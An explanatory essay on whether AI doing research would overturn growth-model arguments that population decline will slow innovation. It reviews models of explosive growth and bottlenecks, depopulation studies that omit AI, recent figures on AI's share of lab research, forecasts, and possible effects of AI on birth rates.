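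The other way out is to automate the production of goods as well. More knowledge then raises output, a richer economy buys more machines and computing, and these raise both output and research. Suppose machines do a fraction *m* of the work of making goods and AI does a fraction *s* of research, and that people and machines are partial substitutes in both. Aghion and colleagues' result for this case, in the notation used here, depends on

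*s* / [β(1 − *m*)].

If this ratio is one, a constant population can sustain steady growth forever. If it is below one, lasting growth needs a growing population. If it is above one, growth keeps accelerating without any population growth, and in the model, output becomes infinite on a definite date. Economists call this explosive growth. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so this result suggests that something outside the model will limit growth.

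With β = 3, even complete automation of research (*s* = 1) leads to an explosion only if machines do more than two thirds of the work in producing goods. In this kind of model, *m* equals the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, which was 42% in US private business in 2023. Automating research would therefore not be enough on its own. In a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

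Jones and Tonetti use their own measure, Φ, of the strength of this feedback. If Φ is below one, income per person grows in the long run at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the rate of population growth. If Φ is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. They estimate that Φ is 0.95 if AI continues the past pattern of automation, and 2.06 if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

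At the lower figure, a Φ of 0.95, each percentage point of population growth eventually supports 19 points of income growth, compared with a third of a point in the model without AI. AI that falls just short of making growth self-sustaining would make population growth far more valuable than it is now. Both simulations assume that the population grows by 1% a year. If the population shrinks and Φ is below one, the formula gives no positive long-run growth rate. Jones has tended to treat AI and population decline separately. In a talk on AI, published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he mentioned his worry that population growth might turn negative and then said it was "not our topic today".

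Depopulation can even prevent an explosion. Suppose the feedback is strong enough that growth rises with knowledge, so that *g* is proportional to *L* · *A*^½. If growth starts at 1% a year, the explosion comes after 200 years with a constant population. With a population that shrinks by 1% a year, it never comes, and knowledge levels off at four times its starting level. But if AI has already raised growth to 3% a year when the decline begins, the explosion comes after 67 years with a constant population and after 110 years with a shrinking one. In models like this, a shrinking population does the most harm when AI's effect on growth starts small.

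### The dispute over explosive growth

The most direct argument for an explosion is that the number of AI researchers could grow far faster than the number of human researchers ever has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same idea production function, with λ = ¾ and β = 2.4. If the effective number of researchers grew fivefold every year for a decade, productivity would end up about 50 times as high, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Ideas still get harder to find in this calculation, but the growth in researchers more than offsets that. The result depends on AI being close to a full substitute for human researchers.

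Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research. Discoveries in one field make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other fields makes growth explode within six years.

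The main argument against an explosion in growth is that bottlenecks would limit it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing by about 2% a year. To show why, Jones and Tonetti use an extreme example in which AI does a third of the work in the economy, measured by its share of GDP, in unlimited quantities and at no cost. With σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by only 18%, because everything else would still be scarce. The calculation leaves out the further gain from moving the people who did that work into other jobs. The result also depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples.

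Bottlenecks slow the acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but do not always prevent it. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve like computers, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the version Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones sums this up by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for.

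In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The two sides may be closer than their forecasts suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that their result survives bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, and Jones accepts that growth takes off once AI has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks. They differ mostly on how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, a pace that the growth models either assume or extrapolate from the past.

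Aghion and colleagues raise two other objections, which don't depend on a shortage of people. First, if the easy discoveries are running out, they are running out for AI too. An AI system may be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". It might, however, avoid the years that human researchers spend learning what others already know. Second, physical laws limit some essential technologies, for example by capping the efficiency of power plants.

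AI research itself may run short of computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well research labor can replace computing. The estimate depends heavily on how the research is modeled. If progress requires experiments on the scale of the largest AI systems, a shortage of computing could hold it back even after AI does all the research labor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility that, with a huge number of AIs doing research at the same time, output would grow less than in proportion to their number, which would mean a lower λ in the idea production function.

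These objections make an explosion less likely, but they add little support to the case against depopulation. A bottleneck makes people more valuable only if people can relieve it. More engineers cannot change the laws of thermodynamics, and if chips are scarce, an extra person's value depends on how much that person adds to the chip supply.

The critics' argument against Spears and Geruso does not require an explosion either. AI would remove the ceiling if it just kept research input from shrinking, which under the task model means automating about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario for this century is consistent with AI offsetting the loss of researchers for as long as automation continues.

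### Faster research on smaller ideas

All of these models treat research input as a quantity, so more of it always means faster progress. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) examine what kind of research a firm would choose to do with AI's help, and find conditions under which more automation slows the growth of knowledge.

In their model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas. Ideas from distant fields are harder to combine than ideas from neighboring fields, but lead to larger improvements when the combination succeeds. People and AI are partial substitutes, and AI does a fraction of the tasks. A successful firm has a monopoly on its product until the next innovation displaces it.

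Automation then has two opposing effects on what a firm attempts. It makes distant combinations easier, which encourages bolder projects. But it also helps the firm's rivals and draws more of them into research, so each monopoly ends sooner. Bold innovations are especially vulnerable to this competition because they open new areas for rivals to work in. Past a certain level of automation, firms settle for safer, incremental projects. This reversal depends on the assumption that bold innovations create more opportunities for rivals than modest ones do. Without it, automation always pushes firms toward more distant ideas.

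Progress can speed up even as research becomes less ambitious. With the model's standard settings, firms start to choose nearer ideas once AI does about 80% of the tasks, but knowledge grows ever faster because innovations come so often. In another version, distant ideas bring larger gains and open more opportunities, and new firms crowd each other less. Firms then start to choose nearer ideas when AI does about 25% of the tasks, and the growth of knowledge peaks when AI does about 70%. Beyond that point, the greater number of innovations no longer makes up for their smaller size.

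Bazzichi and colleagues cite some evidence that AI narrows research. In a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. The finding fits their conclusion but does not test their mechanism, since academic scientists do not usually depend on temporary monopolies. For the same reason, the model applies less well to publicly funded research, where scientists can pursue distant ideas whether or not anyone profits from them.

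The slowdown also offers little support for the claim that the world needs more people. It happens because innovators lose their rewards too quickly, and more human researchers would mean more rivals. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer-lasting protection for innovators could encourage bolder research, and a government could provide that protection whatever the population size.

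## What depopulation studies say and assume about AI

If AI can do researchers' work, a study that leaves it out could badly overstate the harm from depopulation. Saying that economists "assume away" AI could mean that they never mention it, that they discuss it but leave it out of their models, or that they judge it too unlikely or too far off to change their results.

An economist who judges that AI will come too late is making a forecast and should give evidence for it. Leaving AI out of a model isn't a forecast, but the model's results then depend on people continuing to do the research. This condition matters more for some results than for others, since some findings about depopulation have nothing to do with research.

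### Forecasts of births

*Terra Incognita* reports several such findings. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fit a statistical model with a single shared factor to data from 236 countries since 1950, and find that the shared component peaked in 1978. Birth rates have fallen mostly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the trend to modernity, which makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third.

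Population forecasts do not depend on who does the world's research, so a predicted peak around 2056 could be right even if machines made every discovery. AI would make that forecast wrong by changing how many children people have or how long they live, for instance if machines took over enough childcare to make a third child cheap to raise.

In the prologue of *After the Spike*, Spears and Geruso doubt that AI would raise birth rates enough to reverse the decline. They also write that better lives do not come automatically with the passing of time: "People have to achieve them." The AI objection disputes this premise. It is right about history, but applied to the next two centuries it rules out AI that makes discoveries by itself. Their argument about ideas depends on this premise.

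### Models in which only people do research

Jones says AI could overturn the Empty Planet result, but he leaves it out of the model, where people are the only research input and the factor *a* stays fixed. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, he also raises the longer-term prospect that AI "could augment or even replace people as researchers", a line reproduced in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. Whether knowledge still has a ceiling depends on whether AI augments researchers or replaces them.

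Journalists noticed the same gap early. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) reported Jones's worry about a shrinking supply of people alongside the news that AI models were already making inventions, including a new antibiotic.

Budolfson and colleagues, who compared depopulation with stabilization in a climate model, never mention artificial intelligence, automation or robots. They had probably heard of the issue, since they thank Phil Trammell, who co-wrote a review of AI and economic growth, for comments. Their list of what the analysis leaves out includes other environmental harms, the lower cost of educating a smaller generation and the value of the additional lives, but not AI.

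In their equation for productivity growth, *a* varies so that productivity follows the path already in the climate model. Any effect of AI on that path can only enter through *a*, so AI can make each worker more productive but cannot do research without one. In the terms used earlier, the model allows AI to be a strict complement but not a substitute.

They come closest to the AI objection in a variant that makes research depend on total output, because people need laboratories and computers to produce knowledge. They add that even if capital were the only input to research, a larger population would support more capital and therefore more discoveries.

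This answers part of the objection. In their kind of production model, if society saves a fixed share of its income and knowledge is held constant, the stock of machines ends up proportional to the number of workers as long as machines do less than all of the work. But the adjustment is slower when machines do more of the work. If machines wear out at 10% a year, half of the adjustment to a larger workforce takes about 10 years when they do 30% of the work and about 140 years when they do 95%, by which time much else will have changed.

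### The argument that AI may come too late

Geruso and Spears write in *With a Whimper* that humanity may be racing toward abundance, but "depopulation could win the race." They wrote the chapter in 2023 for a volume on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a high priority because so many people could live in it. They grant that an optimist might expect robotic wombs and "synthetic nannies" to replace the work of having and raising children, or expect minds without human bodies to have the experiences that matter. But they ask whether anyone should be confident that this will happen in the next 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has spiraled downward.

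They don't say that it will, and they give no probability, although they do cite a 90% chance that the world's birth rate stays below replacement until 2300.

The doubt has some merit because Geruso and Spears treat advanced AI as something that people have yet to invent. A shrinking population could then delay the technology that would make population size unimportant. The argument weakens once AI systems help develop better ones, because progress then depends less on the number of human scientists.

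Whether AI arrives in time also depends on how small a population can be and still sustain complex technology. Geruso and Spears use a threshold of 10 million births a year, about 7% of the present number, which they call arbitrary. If the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate when they wrote, births would fall below that threshold in 2445. At South Korea's rate of about 1.0, they would fall below it in 2270. By this test, AI has more than two centuries to arrive, although slower innovation would do some harm well before then.

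In a footnote, Geruso and Spears return to the possibility that a shrinking society loses knowledge, since Jones's model leaves out the resources needed to keep knowledge usable. They allow that better information technology might more than make up for the loss, but add, "Or, maybe not."

They make a larger concession in their conclusion. They consider the hope that humanity will pass on "the baton of wellbeing" to AI systems that have good experiences of their own, and accept that human depopulation might then be "no big deal". They again reply with a question: "But are you sure?" This concession goes further than the AI objection, which needs only machines that can do research, whether or not they can enjoy their lives.

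The chapter calls for research into why birth rates are falling and how societies might respond, and says that nobody has a policy ready yet. Uncertainty about AI is a reasonable ground for funding some demographic research, but a much weaker one for an expensive program to raise births.

### Spears's answer to a host who grants the point

Spears gave his fullest answer on the podcast Hear This Idea in 2025. The host, Fin Moorhouse, works at the research organization Forethought and helps run its podcast on transformative AI. He asked Spears whether AI might raise birth rates and, separately, whether it would remove the reasons to worry about depopulation.

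On births, Moorhouse imagined cheap automated schooling and robots that help raise children. Spears agreed that birth rates would rise if having a child stopped being any trouble. But he said parenting is relentless, with a child to put to bed every night and get up every morning. He thought a world where machines did all of that might also offer adults new pleasures that competed with having children. He doubted that the burden of parenting would fall far enough any time soon. He considered depopulation likely enough to deserve attention now, but not certain.

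Moorhouse then asked him what would be left of the case for people if AI had largely replaced them as a source of ideas, so that nobody needed a human specialist in a rare disease.

Spears first argued that good experiences need somebody to have them, so a depopulating world will contain fewer. If someone wanted to stipulate that AI would be good at enjoying things in a morally relevant way, he said, "then great." He also argued that people get what they want partly because other customers want it too, and AI may not want the same things.

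Both answers accept Moorhouse's supposition. Spears questioned it only afterwards, arguing, as he also did to Pethokoukis, that AI may complement researchers. His examples of earlier complements were the factory, the waterwheel, the pencil and the spreadsheet. He said, "Is that the path we're on? I don't know." But he thought people should not be too sure AI will substitute for researchers, even if it becomes very good at research.

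This doesn't answer the question, because Moorhouse had already supposed that the replacement had happened. It is a reason to doubt that the replacement will happen, and its strength depends on evidence about AI that the interview didn't cover.

Spears said that the most important argument for stabilization is the goodness of people's lives, and that he would not have written the book if he didn't think this was a core reason to prefer it. He thinks the economic benefits matter because they might allow stabilization to pay for itself over the long term.

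Moorhouse observed that life could get even better whether AI replaces human work or complements it. Spears agreed and argued that this supports his side. He reasoned that anyone choosing when two more children should live would pick today over 400 years ago, and that if lives will be better still in a few centuries, there is more reason to want people around to live them.

So if AI succeeds, it would weaken one of his arguments and strengthen another. His case, which many readers encounter as an economic one, would then rest mainly on ethics. Readers who were persuaded by Jones's equations but don't think an added good life makes the world better would be left with little besides the point about customers.

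Spears and Geruso also discussed AI in the BCG Henderson Institute's *After the Spike with Dean Spears and Michael Geruso*, an interview with the institute's global leader, Nikolaus Lang. They spend six minutes on the potential for AI and robotics to replace humans, and the institute says they explain why these technologies "will not replace humans".

That claim is firmer than "I don't know", but it is also broader. The objection to the argument from ideas requires only that AI do nearly all research, which it could do without replacing people as parents or customers. Someone could therefore agree with the institute's headline and still think Jones's ceiling will never bind.

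### Whether leaving AI out is a fault

Economists routinely change one thing in a model and hold the rest fixed. They had good reason to do so here, because nobody in 2022 could have measured how much of the world's research AI would be doing in 2100. If they had built a model around a guess, its results would have reflected the guess more than the effects of population.

However, holding other things equal gives a dependable answer only if population has roughly the same effect whatever else happens. In the growth models, the effect depends heavily on how well AI substitutes for researchers, so there is no single answer until a study specifies what it holds equal, including AI's capabilities.

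Budolfson and colleagues make this kind of argument about the climate. They argue that a smaller population would not greatly reduce warming, because emissions per person will already be much lower by the time the population changes much. In their simplest example, emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year. Stabilizing a population that would otherwise shrink by 0.2% a year then adds only about 5% to all the carbon dioxide that humanity ever emits.

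A critic can apply the same reasoning to ideas. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that the share of tasks left to people in US business has fallen by about 1.7% a year, almost the same pace. If people's share of research fell that fast from now on, it would be about 40% of its present level by 2080, when the populations in Budolfson and colleagues' two scenarios first differ by 10%, and 5% by 2200. In that case, the additional people would arrive after research had stopped depending much on them.

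The parallel is inexact because bottlenecks in research could make people's importance fall more slowly than their share of the tasks. Emissions simply add up, so each person's contribution shrinks as emissions per person fall. Even so, the critic asks only that economists treat research the way Budolfson and colleagues treat emissions.

They also considered a technology that does not yet operate at scale. One extension of their model lets societies remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, starting in 2150. The larger population can afford to remove more, and after about 60 years its world is cooler than the smaller population's. They could have added a similar extension for AI.

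*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) shows that a detailed demographic model can include automation, so complexity is not a good reason to leave it out. The model covers 99% of the world's population, in 17 regions, to the end of this century. People pass through childhood, work and retirement, and each country decides every year whether to adopt the most advanced automation technology available to it. The machines in the model help to produce goods, so it does not settle who will make discoveries.

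How much omitting AI matters depends on the finding. Budolfson and colleagues' main comparison, between the climate costs of a larger population and its economic benefits, holds up surprisingly well. If climate damage comes to a tenth of output, the additional warming costs about 0.4% of output in 2200, while the productivity gain is more than 10%. If AI can partially substitute for human researchers, the gain shrinks roughly in line with people's share of research. AI would have to do about 95% of the research before the gain fell to the level of the climate cost.

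The table extends this to other findings, on the assumption that AI increasingly substitutes for researchers.

| Finding | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Births worldwide are probably already too low to replace each generation (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick) | Nothing, unless AI also changes how many children people have |
| The innovation gains from a larger population exceed its climate costs (Budolfson and colleagues) | Holds until AI does about 95% of research |
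| Productivity is over 10% higher by 2200 if population stabilizes (Budolfson and colleagues) | The gap shrinks roughly in line with people's share of research |
| Knowledge reaches a ceiling if population keeps shrinking (Jones) | The ceiling disappears if AI effort grows fast enough |

Forecasts of births ordinarily leave out AI, and the omission does little harm to the comparison with climate costs. It becomes a fault when someone cites the estimate of lost innovation from a model that omits AI as a reason to raise birth rates, because the true loss could be close to zero or larger than the estimate.

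### How writers on AI treat population

Economists who study AI, by contrast, tend to leave out population. Trammell and Korinek sort the models in their review by how AI affects capital. If AI raises output, capital can "self-replicate", and if AI produces knowledge, capital can "self-improve". In both cases machines multiply and drive growth, much as people do in Jones's model, so the number of people is easy to overlook.

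Jones and Tonetti's simulations assume that the population grows by 1% a year, which would make it 64% larger after 50 years. In the UN's central projection, the world's population never becomes more than about a quarter larger than it is now. This difference matters most if AI falls just short of making economic growth self-sustaining.

Some writers discuss depopulation and AI together. The newsletter Faster, Please calls it an "amazing coincidence" that smart machines are rising just as humanity stops replacing itself. Fernández-Villaverde discusses both trends in the Mercatus Center's *Jesus Fernandez-Villaverde on Demographic Trends, Recent Macroeconomic Developments*. A model that combined them would need to project both the size of the population and how heavily research still depends on people, and its results would depend largely on which fell first.

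## Whether AI will arrive before population decline matters

According to *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?*, demographers think in decades and technologists in years, and many of them never engage with each other's work. Assessing the AI objection requires comparing the two timescales, because its third premise is that AI will take over research before depopulation does much harm.

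### How slowly population responds

In Budolfson and colleagues' stabilization path, fertility rises immediately to replacement in every country where it is below that level. Their co-author Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, reports that even this makes the world's population in 2100 only 17% larger than on the UN's baseline path. The gap is smaller in every earlier year, and any real recovery would be slower, so a return to replacement could add at most about 17% this century.

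Population responds slowly to changes in births because most of the people who will be alive in the next few decades have already been born. About 75% of Americans in 2050 will be over 24, so they were born before 2026. A 10% fall in births would therefore make the US population in 2050 only 2.5% smaller, and most of the missing people would be too young to work. Even halving births would make it only 12.5% smaller.

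Kuruc uses these facts to support the team's argument that population changes too late to affect the climate much. On Hear This Idea, Spears made the same point with the example of a child born today, who would be deciding whether to have children in about 2055. The world needs to be much further along with decarbonization by then.

In the simulations, a jump in fertility to replacement level adds less than 0.1°C to warming by 2200. This result comes from a scenario with substantial emissions until 2100 and nearly 3.5°C of warming by then, so it does not depend on optimism about climate policy. If emissions also continue throughout the twenty-second century, the larger population adds as much as a third of a degree, but even the smaller one faces six degrees of warming. Kuruc adds that a larger population can more easily afford protection such as sea walls, because their cost does not depend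 on the number of taxpayers.

Spears uses air pollution in China to show how fast damage per person can fall. In the decade or so after the severe smog of 2013, China's population grew by about 50 million, but particle pollution fell by more than half because the government closed coal plants and enforced its rules.

### The same reasoning applied to ideas

Kuruc's conclusion covers what he calls "transitory concerns like climate mitigation". A critic who applied the team's treatment of emissions to research would call the need for human researchers transitory too. This parallel is an inference from the team's method, and neither Kuruc nor Spears draws it.

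The parallel holds even if AI does not arrive soon. In Budolfson and colleagues' estimates, more than two thirds of the productivity gap in 2200 opens up after 2100. If AI took over research as late as 2100, the gap would stop growing at about 3%, or three years of progress.

The best reply is that the climate result holds even if climate policy fails, while the result for ideas depends on AI succeeding. In Kuruc's worst case, emissions continue for another century or more, and population still makes little difference to warming. But population makes nearly the full difference that Budolfson and colleagues estimate if AI never takes over much research, or if it takes over most research tasks and then gets stuck at a bottleneck that people could relieve. The parallel can therefore still hold if AI is delayed by several decades, but not if it fails permanently.

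Renewable power has become much cheaper, and engineers can describe in detail how an electricity grid would run without coal, but nobody can yet give a comparable description of a medical laboratory that runs without people.

If AI does succeed, it becomes harder to ignore a drawback of larger populations that Kuruc dismisses, which is that more people have to share the same farmland, minerals and other natural resources. Owners of natural resources have received between 2.5% and 7.5% of the world's income over the last fifty years, and from this he estimates that a 1% smaller population would raise income per person by about 0.05%, a tiny but lasting effect. The stabilized population of 2200 is about 90% larger than the shrinking one, so the loss comes to roughly 3% of income. This hardly matters next to a productivity gain of more than 10%. But if AI did two thirds of the research and the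 gain shrank in proportion, the two would be about equal. AI might also raise or lower the value of natural resources.

### How much research AI does now

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI can do. On November 18, OpenAI published its latest figures for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves, in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better choices could explain part of the rise. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at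 writing the code that runs finished models.

The 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not the share of research that AI does. A research project also involves many tasks. If a project needed ten tasks in a row and nobody checked the work in between, agents that succeeded at 46% of tasks would complete about one project in 2,400. At 79%, they would complete about one in eleven. The people who check and repair the work therefore still matter a great deal. OpenAI also says that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

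In a survey from the same report, the median respondent of 101 would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the respondents are right, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. With 1.6 children per two adults, a population takes about 70 years to shrink by 40%. So if agents helped the rest of science as much as OpenAI's researchers think they help AI research, they would make up for about 70 years of decline.

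This calculation is generous because the question was hypothetical, the respondents work at a company that sells agents, and much of their work is writing code, which suits agents unusually well. It also describes a one-time gain, so population decline would eventually outweigh it unless the agents kept improving. However, the respondents would give up only 30% of their computing power to keep the agents, which suggests that a shortage of computing power limits their work more than a shortage of colleagues does.

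Having good ideas may be harder to automate than carrying them out. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about AI agents' judgment. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them, but they said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage would last.

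Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind these figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

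Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, by contrast found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

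Both statements can be true. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, a lab needs ever more research effort to keep its pace, and AI could be supplying the additional effort. Progress would then look steady even though AI was doing a growing share of the work. That would be enough to support the AI objection, which does not depend on progress speeding up. But steady progress is just as consistent with AI contributing little, so Google's finding does not show which is happening.

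The longer trend is clearer. METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete about half the time. Globaia reports that this length grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, doubling about every six months, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable. If the trend continued, AI could complete tasks that take a person a year by about 2030. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* show progress speeding up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

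### From proofs to laboratories and clinics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can make original discoveries. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs that a computer can check. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models, with no human input, had found the core of an algorithm that a standard hypothesis had ruled out.

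These results make it hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Some of the releases contained mistakes. The day after its October announcement, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. People found the mistakes quickly because they can check a proof without waiting for real-world events.

This is also partly why AI is so good at mathematics. Companies train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers, which requires a fast and reliable way to check answers. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes especially striking advances where answers are easy to verify. Once trained, a model can also try thousands of proofs and keep the one that works, whereas testing thousands of drugs on patients to find one that works would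 be illegal and too expensive.

Success with proofs is therefore weak evidence about medicine or engineering. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The evidence from the natural sciences is also thinner. OpenAI published examples of how GPT-5, one of its older models, had helped scientists, but described them as curated illustrations rather than a systematic sample and said expert oversight remained essential.

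According to i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, which summarizes a Google DeepMind report, even a perfect automated scientist would have to wait for experiments. If a project takes one year of thinking and two years of experiments, an AI that thinks instantly would shorten it from three years to two.

Slow experiments do not automatically make people more valuable, because cells grow at the same speed whether the world has 10 billion people or 2 billion. A larger population can run more experiments at once, but this advantage lasts only until robots can run them too. A larger population also has more patients for clinical trials. A disease that affects one person in five million, an example from the Hear This Idea interview, would have 2,000 patients in a world of 10 billion and 400 in a world of 2 billion. A trial that needs 500 volunteers would be possible only in the larger world, whether people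 or AI designed the drug.

Many useful ideas don't come from proofs or laboratories. In the same interview, Spears described kangaroo mother care, a way of keeping premature babies warm and encouraging breastfeeding. Doctors and nurses in Colombia who lacked incubators developed it from what mothers and midwives had always done, and nurses in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh now teach it to new mothers. He would also include better ways of running a kindergarten or teaching children to read.

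Discoveries like these come from people who notice, while doing their jobs, that something works better. AI could spread such ideas or find them in hospital records, but somebody has to try them on a ward. This is the strongest reason to think that innovation will need people for a long time. How strong it is depends on how much progress comes from such discoveries, which the idea production function does not distinguish from any others. It also holds only as long as people do these jobs, because if robots came to do most of the nursing, they would be the ones in a position to notice what works better.

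### What forecasters expect

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means, roughly, AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than transformative AI, since most people could not do a scientist's job.

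The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel estimated when AI will outperform even 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs, and the medians exclude any chance its members gave to AI reaching the bar after this century or never.

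Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that such dates matter much. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the timing of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. Hospitals, regulators and companies take time to change how they work.

The table sets the forecasts for AI beside the dates for population.

| Year | Population | AI |
|---|---|---|
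| 2028 | Still growing | Minimal AGI more likely than not to have arrived (Legg) |
| 2042 | The number of people turning 30 starts to fall | |
| 2047–2050 | | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute medians) |
| 2080 | A jump to replacement today would have added just under 10% | |
| 2100 | It would have added 17%, and about 3% to productivity | |
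| 2200 | It would have added about 90%, and over 10% to productivity | |

Even the panel's dates put AI well ahead of any large effect from population decline. If AI reaches the panel's bar in 2050 and institutions need another fifty years to make full use of it, the larger population would have a productivity lead of about 3% by 2100. Slow adoption might disappoint investors for decades, but it does little to support the argument from ideas unless it takes more than a century or is never completed. Defenders of that argument have a stronger case if they rely on the physical and practical work that the panel's question leaves out, or on the chance that AI never reaches the panel's bar.

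### Whether AI would change birth rates

The population column assumes that AI leaves birth rates alone. It could affect them in several ways, which are easier to compare after splitting the birth rate in two, as Spears does:

children per woman = share of women who become mothers × children per mother

If 80% of women become mothers and have two children each, the average across all women is 1.6. Mothers would need to have an average of 2.5 children to bring it back to two.

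Cheaper childcare would work mainly by encouraging parents to have another child. Spears doubts that anything short of removing the whole burden would do much, because countries that subsidize childcare more heavily do not have higher birth rates, and birth rates fell even as washing machines, dishwashers and infant formula made parenting easier. He expects artificial wombs to disappoint for a similar reason. His family had three miscarriages before ending up with two children, and he thinks that if they could have ordered a baby at the push of a button, they would have had the same number with much less pain.

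Household appliances are weaker evidence than they seem, because birth rates might have fallen even faster without them. Subsidized childcare is a closer comparison, but it covers only working hours, so parents still care for their children at night, on weekends and during illnesses. Spears limits his claim that affordability explains little to the range of costs seen so far, and a household robot that parents trusted to look after a sick child at night would move costs far outside that range.

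But AI would also improve the alternatives to having children. Spears thinks that comforting a sick child at night is about as unpleasant as it was a century ago, and the cuddle afterwards about as nice, while careers, education and entertainment have become much more attractive. If AI improves everything except parenting, it will push birth rates down. It will raise them only if it improves parenting more than it improves the other ways adults could spend their time.

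AI companions are one such alternative, and they would mainly affect the share of women who become mothers. If some people settled for an artificial partner and that share fell from 80% to 70%, the average number of children per woman would drop from 1.6 to 1.4, even if mothers still had two children each. Mothers would then need nearly 2.9 children each to bring the average back to two. The effect would probably vary between countries. In India, where marriage is nearly universal and few women are childless, the birth rate has fallen almost entirely because mothers have fewer children.

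Losing work to AI would leave people with more time for children but less money and security. Spears mentions research in which young women who won a lottery had no more children afterward than those who played and lost, so payments to replace lost wages might not raise birth rates. India's birth rate is below two children per woman even though only about 40% of Indian women are in the labor force, so more time at home may not raise birth rates either. Neither comparison shows what happens when people lose jobs they had expected to keep. An International Monetary Fund study cited in *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?* found that US regions that adopted AI fastest between 2010 and 2021 had larger falls in employment, with men among the hardest hit. Births could fall if such men become less likely to marry, though this is a guess.

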